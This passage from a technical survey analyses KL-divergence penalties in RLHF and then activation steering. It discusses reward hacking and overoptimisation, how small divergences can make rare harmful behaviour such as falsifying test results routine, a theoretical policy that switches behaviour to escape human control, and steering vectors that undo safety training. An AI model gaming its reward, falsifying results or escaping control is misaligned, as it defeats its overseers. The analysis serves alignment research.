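Bai and colleagues guessed that their straight line might be an upper limit on reward for a given divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a version of this for any policy, however someone trains it. The theorem requires the reward to have sub-Gaussian tails under the reference policy, which means that extreme rewards are no more common than under some normal distribution. Formally, there must be a number s such that, for every t,

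log E[exp(t(r − μ))] ≤ t²s²/2

where E is the average over the reference policy's responses. The gain is then at most s√(2KL).

The proof uses the identity from the derivation of π\*, with any positive t in place of 1/β. Since a divergence cannot be negative, t times the gain is at most KL + log E[exp(t(r − μ))] for any policy. The tail condition makes this at most KL + t²s²/2. Dividing by t bounds the gain by KL/t + ts²/2, which is smallest at t = √(2KL)/s, so the gain is at most s√(2KL).

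When the reward is normally distributed, s equals σ and π\* reaches the bound. In general, s is at least σ and can be much larger. In the example where good responses start at 1%, σ is 0.10 but s is 0.33, so the bound at 1.61 nats is 0.59. The actual gain of 0.49 is within this bound but far above σ√(2KL). Someone who measures only the reward's standard deviation can therefore badly underestimate how much a policy's score can change within a given KL divergence.

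A reward with a fixed range always has sub-Gaussian tails, but Mroueh notes that most reward models have no fixed range, because their last layer can output any number. With somewhat fatter tails, which he calls sub-gamma, the bound gains a term proportional to the KL divergence, so the reward can grow faster than √KL. With even heavier tails, there may be no such bound. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) extends the analysis to a softer best-of-n, which does not always pick the top response, and again finds that the improvement in true reward can grow no faster than √KL. A bound on the proxy reward does not guarantee that the gold reward rises, since a policy can overoptimise the proxy.

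Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replaced the bound with an exact formula for the optimal policy:

gain = β [KL(π\*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π\*)]

The formula follows from the definition of π\*, which rearranges to r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z. Subtracting the average of r under π_ref from its average under π\* gives β times the sum of the two divergences. This requires no assumption about tails except that π\* exists. For example, when good responses rise from 1% to 50%, β is 0.218 and the divergences are 1.61 and 0.64 nats, so the formula gives 0.49, the correct gain.

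Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that their theorem disproves the √KL scaling. It does so as a general law, but the two formulas agree wherever the small-change argument applies, and at every size of change if the reward is normally distributed. For a small change, the two divergences are nearly equal, so each is about σ²/(2β²) and the gain is about σ²/β, which is proportional to √KL. The results of Bai and colleagues are therefore compatible with the new formula, which matters most when rewards are skewed and the change is large.

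A developer can also estimate the gain before any training, because it equals the covariance between the reward and the weight exp(r/β)/Z over the reference policy's responses. The developer can sample responses from the reference policy, score them and calculate how much reward the best possible policy would gain at each β. Fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt were typically enough, though a small β needs more because a few high-scoring responses then carry most of the weight.

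Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared this limit with real methods on two tasks. They used a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and a seven-billion-parameter model to respond safely to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Best-of-n stayed close to the limit throughout. PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, gained only a fraction as much reward for the same divergence, even after an extensive search for good settings.

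The small-change argument suggests one reason. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each response by 1 + δ, where δ is small and varies between responses. The gain is the covariance of δ with the reward, and the divergence is half the variance of δ, so

gain ≈ ρσ√(2KL)

where ρ is the correlation between δ and the reward. The optimal policy has a correlation of 1. If training also changes habits of phrasing that have no effect on the reward, ρ falls, and the policy uses up divergence for nothing. The plot of reward against √KL remains straight, only less steep. A network also has to use the same weights for every prompt, while the theoretical limit treats each prompt separately, so some of the shortfall may be unavoidable.

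The comparison covers fairly small divergences. The limit was estimated by reweighting 10,000 responses per prompt, which cannot produce a divergence above log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. Longer runs can reach 50 or 100 nats, and it is still unclear how far PPO falls short of the limit there.

### How developers use KL penalties now

Penalties are still common when the reward is a learned model. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) describes them as the most common way to limit reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward model to raise its score. But developers have changed how they set β. According to Lambert, the first researchers to apply RLHF to language models, in 2019, chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β by up to 2% at each update, raising it if the policy had drifted too far and lowering it if the policy had not drifted enough. Developers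 later moved to a small fixed value. An open-source training library that Lambert cites uses 0.05. If the reward were normally distributed with σ = 1, the optimal policy at that β would be 200 nats from the reference policy. Fixing β at 0.05 therefore limits the divergence much less tightly than a target of, say, 10 nats would.

Some recent work still sets a divergence budget directly. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) uses a KL penalty of 0.1 in almost all its applications and also reweights training samples exponentially by reward. For each starting point, it searches for the reweighting strength that produces a fixed divergence. When a few attempts score far above the rest, that strength is low, which keeps those attempts from dominating the update.

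Another approach is to periodically reset the reference policy to the current one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that resets worked better than a weaker penalty, and better than keeping the original reference policy with a penalty of β/i in round i. In theory, resets and the β/i penalty have the same optimum, since each full round with resets multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β). The paper's explanation is that resets keep the policy close to the region where the reward model proved reliable in the previous round.

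Resets also let small changes accumulate. If the reward is normally distributed, ten rounds that each move the policy 0.5 nats from its latest reference leave it 50 nats from the first reference, because the gain grows tenfold and the divergence a hundredfold. The penalty in each round is still based on only 0.5 nats, so a developer has to keep measuring from the first reference to know the total change.

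Many developers drop the KL penalty when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Lambert argues that such rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models are. Maximising them can also require little divergence from the reference policy. If the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time, keeping only its correct answers, in their original proportions, gives a perfect score with a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

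Without a penalty, however, the objective does not favour that policy over others with a perfect score. A policy that repeats a single correct answer every time scores equally well, as does one that has lost unrelated abilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out more generally that at β = 0 the objective contains no reference to the original model, which makes catastrophic forgetting possible.

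Several large recipes omit the KL penalty despite this risk. *GLM-5* (2026), an open-weight Chinese model, removed the KL term from its reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert reports that Moonshot's recipes for Kimi K2 to K3 have no reference policy. *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training command-line agents, also sets β to zero. According to Lambert, its developers had found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

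These recipes instead restrict the divergence between the policy being trained and the one that generated its samples. The software that generates responses can assign slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model, and the policy may change while an agent is still working on a long task. In its reasoning training, *GLM-5* ignores tokens whose probabilities under the generation and training software differ by more than a factor of two, and *Tmax* applies a divergence threshold of 0.1. Lambert says that with agents taking 20 or more turns, this mismatch has become a more pressing cause of failure than drift from the starting model.

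Training without a KL penalty sometimes fails. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without one, and that a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. Such a small penalty would take only 0.01 off the reward at 100 nats, so it probably helped by steadying training rather than by limiting the final divergence. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, reports a similar problem with a small Gemma model. Without a penalty, the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy soon stopped improving. A β of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero afterwards slowed the fall, and accuracy kept rising for much longer.

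Reinforcement learning also limits drift to some extent without any penalty, because the policy learns from its own responses. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, cited by Lambert, found that among policies that solve a new task, this kind of training tends to reach ones close to the original in KL divergence. They also found that the divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot of its earlier abilities, with an R² of 0.96. This supports using KL divergence as a rough measure of capability loss, at least in their experiments. It does not establish that the loss is second-order, because forgetting could rise steeply with the first fraction of a nat.

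The newer limits on mismatch do not control this total drift, because they compare the policy with the one that produced the latest samples. A long series of permitted steps can still end far from the starting model. *GLM-5* warns that training for one objective after another can cumulatively degrade earlier abilities. The model's training therefore ends with a stage in which it learns to match its own earlier checkpoints, to recover lost skills.

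## Harm that a small KL divergence allows

The square-root law applies to harm as well as to reward, so a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that the added harm is small.

### How far a probability can move

By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence between two policies is K nats, the probability of any event differs between them by at most √(K/2). At 0.02 nats, the limit is 10 percentage points. A fault that appears in half of the reference policy's responses could appear in almost 60% of the trained policy's, and a fault that appears in 5% could appear in almost 10%.

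The proof uses the coin from the discussion of Fisher information. Grouping responses by whether the event happens cannot increase the divergence, so K is at least the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q, the event's probabilities before and after training. A coin's Fisher information is never below 4, so this divergence is at least ½ × 4 × (q − p)², or 2(q − p)². Rearranging gives the inequality. When K is 2 nats or more, the inequality allows the probability to change by up to 100 percentage points, so it does not constrain an RLHF run that ends at tens of nats.

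Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, applies the inequality to the error in a proxy reward. If the error always lies within a range of width M, its average can change by at most M√(K/2). With M = 1, a policy 0.02 nats from the reference could gain 0.1 of proxy reward without any real improvement. Wahi adds that the danger also depends on the direction in which the policy moves. It can move a long way in directions where the proxy is accurate, or a short way onto an exploit that was already close to its usual behaviour. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an automated judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system identified defects no more precisely than before. Given those two rates, the divergence could be as low as 0.72 nats.

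### Rare events

Ten percentage points is an enormous increase for a harm that should almost never happen. Changing an event's probability from p to q requires a divergence of at least

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

and exactly this much if the responses within each group keep their relative probabilities. To raise a one-in-a-million event to 1%, the first term is 0.092 and the second is −0.010, for a total of 0.082 nats. A model that gave one such response a day in a million conversations would then give 10,000.

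| Probability before training | KL needed to raise it to 1% (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 |
| 1 in a million | 0.082 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.151 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.220 |

If the event were a thousand times rarer to begin with, raising it to the same probability would take only 0.07 nats more KL divergence. A developer who relied on a KL limit alone would need to set it at about 0.0004 nats to keep the probability of the one-in-a-million event below one in 10,000.

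The square-root law underestimates such increases, as it does for rare good responses. When the probability of the one-in-a-million event rises to 1%, the actual increase is about 25 times what the law predicts. The policy has changed little on average, but it has made one kind of response 10,000 times as likely.

### Overoptimisation curves

This freedom leads to harm in training only if the reward favours harm, which a learned reward may do by mistake. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of such mistakes. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters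 on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold rewards.

The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d = √KL, two formulas fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

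The best-of-n formula has the same form as the basic calculation of net gain, with a first-order benefit αd and a second-order cost βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 6.25 nats and returns to zero at 25 nats. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. It returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails for very small changes, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

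These curves support the small-change argument up to the peak, although the real benefit can be smaller than the proxy indicates. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent normal noise of the same variance, half of any gain in proxy reward is noise, however small the change. Such noise never makes the gold reward fall, so the decline after the peak must have another cause.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. The penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings. They also advise against using KL divergence to compare methods, since reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n did. They warn that a tiny, well-targeted change could substantially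 alter behaviour while keeping the KL divergence small.

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), rearrange the formula for the optimal policy so that β log(π/π_ref) serves as the reward, then train the policy directly on people's choices between pairs of responses. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. As the divergence grew, the share of the models' summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference summaries rose and then fell. With loose KL limits, this share often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results,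 but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

Rafailov and colleagues found a reason not to simply tighten the KL limit. Models with smaller KL budgets relied more on response length, a simple feature that often goes with human approval. The researchers suggest that a model with little room to change first learns the easiest pattern in the data, whether or not it is the one people care about.

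A revision from September 2026 adds the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the gold rewards of different responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that no policy can gain more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of which suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. Once K passes log(pM), further divergence brings little or no gain. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, that happens at 12.6 nats, and ten times as much data adds only 2.3. To justify 100 nats, a developer would need more than 10⁴³ comparisons. Real reward models generalise between similar responses, and reinforcement learning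 uses divergence inefficiently, so these figures are a rough guide rather than a rule for setting budgets.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, varying M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M. Log M explained 99.0%, too close to √(log M) to tell which is right, although √(log M) fit better for the larger proxies. The theorem predicts that the best achievable reward levels off, but not how much harm a policy does by going further.

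### Heavy-tailed errors

The gold reward in these experiments falls gradually. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a proxy can also fail at a KL divergence close to zero. They write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. If the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target average proxy reward while staying within the limit. If V is light-tailed, its average under a policy with such a small divergence stays close to its average under the reference policy.

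The proof raises the total probability of the responses that score above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. Each scores at least t, so they add at least about c to the average score. This requires a KL divergence of at most about (c/t) log(1/P), where P is their original total probability. For an exponential tail, log(1/P) equals t, so the divergence stays near c for any threshold. For a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

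Suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability P = 1/t³, and the policy raises that probability to c/t, with c = 10. At t = 1,000, the probability rises from one in a billion to 1%, which adds 15 to the average proxy reward with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it rises from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in 100,000, which also adds 15, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. For that smaller divergence and this distribution's standard deviation of 0.87, the square-root law would predict a gain of 0.02.

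"Catastrophic" may be too strong a word for this, because at 0.0003 nats the policy behaves almost exactly as before, and the typical result is wasted optimisation. But the harm can be serious if the rare high-scoring responses do great damage. An agent that deletes a company's records once in 100,000 tasks is dangerous even if its average behaviour is unchanged.

The argument fails when the error is light-tailed. If the error is also independent of the true value V, and V has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true value grow without bound. This result can fail if the error depends on V. In one of their counterexamples, V is normal with variance 1, and the proxy has normally distributed errors only when V is between −1 and 1. The highest scores then come from large positive errors on mediocre responses, and strong optimisation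 brings the average of V back to zero. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains the decline that Gao and colleagues saw.

The researchers also checked two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the Pythia model's scores on random strings of tokens. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, so the researchers searched for strings that it scored highly. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 of reward, which is very little reward for that much divergence. These results are reassuring about the two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings, and light-tailed scores do not prove that the errors are independent.

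Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily. They consider reward tails that fall like exp(−t^θ), which are heavy when θ is below 1. In one example, a selection rule picks the highest of n such rewards with probability c/log n and otherwise picks at random. As n grows, the KL-based measure of selection stays bounded, while the average selected reward grows at least as fast as (log n)^(1/θ − 1). A limit on Rényi divergence, by contrast, keeps the reward finite. Best-of-n also avoids runaway scores, because it never makes a response more than n times as likely. However, the Rényi bound is loose for small changes, because it includes a constant that remains even when the divergence is zero.

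### Chi-squared regularisation

The chi-squared divergence, a close relative of the Rényi divergence of order 2, is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. For a fair coin shifted to 55% heads, it is 0.005, the same as the KL divergence. For the one-in-a-million event raised to a probability of 1%, it is about 50, which is about 600 times the KL divergence. A chi-squared limit can therefore allow ordinary small changes and still prevent a policy from concentrating on a rare response.

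The chi-squared divergence, χ², is also the right measure of how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under the new policy is at most the root-mean-square error under the reference policy times √(1 + 2χ²). Suppose a reward model is perfect except on one response, which the reference policy gives one time in a million and the model overrates by 10 points. Its root-mean-square error under the reference policy is only 0.01. A new policy that gives this response 1% of the time has an average error of 0.1, which is ten times as large and almost exactly equal to the bound. The KL divergence is only 0.08, too small to indicate this increase.

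*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a KL penalty can be too weak to prevent overoptimisation, whatever the value of β. In its example, one response to a prompt has probability ½ under the reference policy and is worth ½. Two other responses each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the data. One is worth 1 and the other 0. There is at least a 6% chance that neither appears in the data, and in that case the learner may mistake the worthless one for the best.

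If β is below 1/(2 log n), the factor exp(r/β) in the optimal policy offsets the rarity of the worthless response, and the policy gives that response about half the time or more. If β is larger, the policy changes too little on a second prompt, where the data do identify the best response. Even with the best β, the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n, so increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million halves it. With a chi-squared penalty, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it.

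Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO by adding the ratio π/π_ref to its logarithm, which combines the two penalties. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the KL penalty allows the optimal policy to make a response up to 485 million times as likely, while the combined penalty allows a factor on the order of 20. Huang and colleagues compared the methods on Reddit summaries:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
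|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, which shows the usual setting, the difference is within the margin of error. The chi-squared term mainly protects developers who train too long or set β too low. With the term, χPO's win rate still fell by 8.5 points over four passes at β = 0.05.

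### Reference policies that imitate people

These limits all measure distance from the reference policy, which only approximates what people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the approximation error can defeat a KL limit. If people never take some action and the reference policy takes it once in a million times, a policy identical to the reference has zero KL divergence from the reference but infinite KL divergence from what people would do.

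Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis, there is another that agrees with it until some unprecedented event and then switches to maximising reward. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two. If the switch adds Δ bits to the program, the imitator gives the second hypothesis at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. A policy that waits for the event and then maximises reward therefore has a KL divergence of at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, from the imitator. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events scarcer, which happens extremely slowly.

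Cohen and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Mixtral, an open model, because real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, with Mixtral as the student, and rewarded it when the student's replies had a positive tone. They capped the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats over a whole 256-token conversation. With the 20-nat cap, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring model rated as neutral. Most of the divergence came at the start, because after several silences Mixtral itself predicts more of them. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

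Twenty nats over 256 tokens is a small rate, less than 0.1 nats per token. In longer conversations with the same total limit, the policy was silent at least as often, so Cohen and colleagues recommend limiting the total KL divergence rather than the rate per token. The experiment supports the claim that a policy can, with little KL divergence, switch to simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It does not test the case that worries them, in which a capable agent uses such a switch to escape human control.

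One proposed alternative is a reference policy that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about people assigns to it, and asks for help when the hypotheses disagree. A system kept within a given KL limit of this policy would also be within that limit of people's actual behavior. Nobody yet knows how to build a good approximation of this policy for a language model.

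### The case for KL limits

Many developers would reply that staying close to a reference policy they have already tested preserves most of its good behaviour. They are right about behaviour that the reference policy almost never shows, such as long, bizarre outputs, but a small KL divergence is poor protection against ordinary misconduct that the policy already shows occasionally. At a divergence of K, an event with original probability p can have a probability of at most (K + log 2)/log(1/p). Kwa and colleagues found a high-scoring string with a probability of about e^−1340, so even at 10 nats a policy could produce it less than 1% of the time. For a one-in-a-million event, the limit at 10 nats is 77%.

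Cohen and colleagues also defend KL divergence against total variation distance, which is the largest change in any event's probability. If a developer limits total variation distance instead, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed reward, even when the reference policy imitates people perfectly. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that actions with zero probability under the reference policy stay at zero.

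KL penalties also have practical support. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports RLHF tests in which training without any regularisation usually improved the starting policy only modestly, while a KL penalty worked reasonably well. A penalty on the size of the training gradient worked better still, especially when the reward model was weak. Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL regularisation cannot by itself explain why RLHF has worked despite flawed rewards. The very weak penalty that Bai and colleagues used is further evidence for this.

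A KL limit also restricts a model's words, not their consequences. An agent can write a fluent, sensible plan that ends with a decision to falsify a test result. If the reference policy makes that decision once in a thousand attempts, training can make it routine with a KL divergence of about 7 nats. A developer who relies on a KL limit therefore needs to know how often the reference policy misbehaves. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million responses without a failure.

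## Steering a model by adding a vector to its activations

A developer can also change a model's behaviour without training it, by altering its internal activity while it runs. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and for each token, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called an activation, to the next. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one or more layers. This leaves the weights unchanged, and the developer can strengthen, weaken or remove the effect at any time.

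In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) concluded that weak steering improves alignment faster than it reduces helpfulness. They proved a lower bound on alignment that rises roughly in proportion to the strength of steering, and an upper bound on helpfulness that falls with the square of the strength.

### Building the vector

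The vector comes from pairs of contrasting examples. To steer against racism, Wolf and colleagues followed each prejudiced statement with two responses, one rejecting it and one agreeing with it. They ran both versions through the model, recorded the activations at each layer and subtracted one set from the other. For each layer, they found the direction in which 128 such differences were largest (the first principal component) and scaled it to length one. To steer with coefficient r, they added r times this vector to the layer's activation. A negative r reverses the direction of steering. They steered 20 layers for racism and nine for harmfulness.

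A simpler method averages the activations over each group of examples and subtracts one average from the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes persona vectors, which apply this method to character traits. An automated pipeline can produce a persona vector from only a written description of the trait.

### The linear benefit

Wolf and colleagues measure alignment as B, the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, which runs from −1 to 1. If B₀ is the value without steering, their first theorem states that

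B ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Its inverse is arctanh, so the limit equals B₀ when r is zero.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the last layer's activation moves a distance λr, proportional to the coefficient r, which is reasonable while r is small. The second, linear separability, is that the direction of this movement separates all aligned answers from all misaligned ones. Each unit of movement then raises the score of any aligned answer relative to any misaligned one by at least a margin Δ.

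A model's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of its scores, so steering multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least exp(Δλr). Since B is the tanh of half the logarithm of those odds, the formula should contain Δλr/2. The theorem as stated leaves out the ½, though the proof includes it. The

 omission doesn't change the shape of the curve.

Under the theorem as stated, the benefit's slope at r = 0 is Δλ(1 − B₀²). With Δλ = 1, the slope is 0.75 for a model that starts at B₀ = −0.5 but only 0.02 for one that starts at −0.99. The second model gives an aligned answer 0.5% of the time, so multiplying its odds of doing so by a modest factor changes little. That model needs a coefficient of 2.65 to reach zero. Weak steering therefore does least for the most misaligned behaviour. The slope is also 0.02 at B₀ = 0.99, but a coefficient of 1 cuts that model's misaligned answers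 from 0.5% to 0.07%, which may matter a great deal.

Separability is a strong requirement. If a few misaligned answers lie on the wrong side, steering raises their probability exponentially too, and the limit that Wolf and colleagues can then prove is slightly weaker and holds only up to some maximum coefficient. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 pairs of concepts and found that steering worked better when a simple linear readout of the activations could identify the concept. If even a more flexible readout could not identify it, no steering method could work.

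### The quadratic cost

Helpfulness, in the second theorem, is the probability P of a correct answer to a question unrelated to the steered behaviour. With P₀ as its value without steering, the theorem states that

P ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)α(1 − ε)(1 + ½λ²σ²β²r²))

There is no reason to expect a vector that steers a model away from racism to favour the right answer to a genetics question over the wrong ones, so Wolf and colleagues make the key assumption that it shifts the score of each likely answer by a random amount from the same distribution. The difference between a wrong answer's shift and the right answer's shift then averages zero.

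In the formula, σ is the standard deviation of these shifts per unit of movement, and β is a constant that depends on the question. The T most likely answers together have probability 1 − ε. Some wrong answers become more likely relative to the right one and others become less likely. α is the smaller group's share of the wrong answers' total probability, so it is at most ½. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − 2/T.

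A question with two possible answers shows why the linear cost vanishes on average. Suppose the model gives the right answer 90% of the time, and steering shifts the log-odds of that answer up or down by 0.5r with equal chance. At r = 0.1, the probability of the right answer becomes 89.5% or 90.4%, with an average of 89.99%. At r = 1, it becomes 84.5% or 93.7%, with an average of 89.1%. When r grows tenfold, the change on each question grows roughly tenfold, but the average loss grows about a hundredfold because the linear parts of the gains and losses cancel.

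The linear terms cancel because the noise is symmetric, whether or not the model is at an optimum, so the argument also applies to a model whose training stopped early. But it fails on any subject where the vector favours wrong answers, and there the drop in performance is first-order. Symmetric noise can also improve performance. If the model had started at 10% on the same question, its average at r = 1 would have risen to 10.9%.

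The theorem gives an upper limit on helpfulness, so it can show that steering reduces helpfulness but not that the reduction is small. It can show a reduction only when the steering is strong. With α = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and λσβ = 0.5, a model that starts at 90% has a limit of 95% at r = 0, and the limit doesn't fall below 90% until r reaches about 3.1. The proof also drops a positive term proportional to r to get a limit in r². The limit is still valid, but its shape isn't evidence that the actual loss is quadratic, so that evidence has to come from experiments.

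*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) shows that steering a model away from a minimum of its loss raises the loss quadratically. In the paper's simplified language model, training has matched every next-token probability in the data exactly, so the loss is at its minimum. Steering with coefficient α (the paper's "strength") then raises the loss by about ½Vα², where V is the variance across tokens of steering's effect on their scores, averaged over contexts. This is the KL formula ½hε², with α as ε and the Fisher information V as h.

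Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven language models by measuring the loss on a million tokens of web text at different steering strengths. In every model, the loss was U-shaped around zero strength. It levelled off at large strengths because normalisation limits the size of the activations and the output eventually stops depending on the prompt. Some of the models had been instruction-trained, which moves a model away from the optimum for web text, so their loss should have some slope at zero. Either that slope is too small to see, or symmetric noise also contributes to the U-shape.

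### Experiments on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta without safety training, towards harmlessness and away from racism. They steered its chat version, which Meta had trained with RLHF, towards harmfulness and racism. They measured harmfulness by counting how many of 100 harmful instructions the models complied with, and racism by counting how many of 100 racist statements the models agreed with.

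All four curves resembled a tanh, with fitted values of 0.5 to 3 for the constant that multiplies r. At a coefficient of 2.5, the behaviour had reversed, with the untrained model giving mostly aligned answers and the chat model mostly misaligned ones. The method therefore undoes safety training as readily as it substitutes for it.

The theorem explains less of this than the good fit suggests. Wolf and colleagues measured the separation between aligned and misaligned answers directly and estimated Δλ at 0.1 to 0.4. Even with Δλ at 0.4, and including the proof's factor of ½, the theorem guarantees only that a model starting at −0.5 will reach at least −0.05 at a coefficient of 2.5. Wolf and colleagues attribute the gap to having measured the separation over the whole range of coefficients, when most of the change happens in a narrower range.

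The smooth curve for harmful instructions is also an average over 100 instructions, whose responses changed at different coefficients. The model always output its most likely next token, so its response to each instruction stayed the same until the coefficient was large enough to change it. A small amount of steering may therefore have no effect on a given request.

Wolf and colleagues measured helpfulness by applying the same vectors while the models answered questions on international law, medical genetics and computer science from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The probability of the correct answer was highest near r = 0, fell roughly as a parabola on both sides and approached the 25% expected from guessing. The chat model's scores on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, also peaked near zero and fell similarly. The assumption about noise was fairly accurate for the MMLU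 questions. Score changes among the ten most likely answers, relative to the correct one, were approximately normally distributed, with a standard deviation proportional to r.

The fitted values of λσβ were 0.33 to 0.66, against 0.1 to 0.4 from direct measurement of the noise. Wolf and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness at a coefficient of 2.5 as "not too great". The next table gives a rough idea of its size. It treats both limits as descriptions of actual behaviour, with Δλ = 1 for alignment and the fitted range of λσβ for helpfulness (setting α to 1 and ε to 0):

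| Coefficient | Aligned answers, from 25% | Aligned answers, from 0.5% | Correct answers, from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 35% | 0.8% | 89.9–90.0% |
| 2.5 | 98% | 43% | 79–87% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99% | 58–79% |

In the first row, the argument works well for a model that already behaves well a quarter of the time. Its alignment rises by ten percentage points, while its helpfulness falls by about a tenth of a point. A model that almost always misbehaves needs a coefficient near 5 to become reliable, and at that size the loss of helpfulness is no longer small.

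### Feature steering in Claude 3 Sonnet

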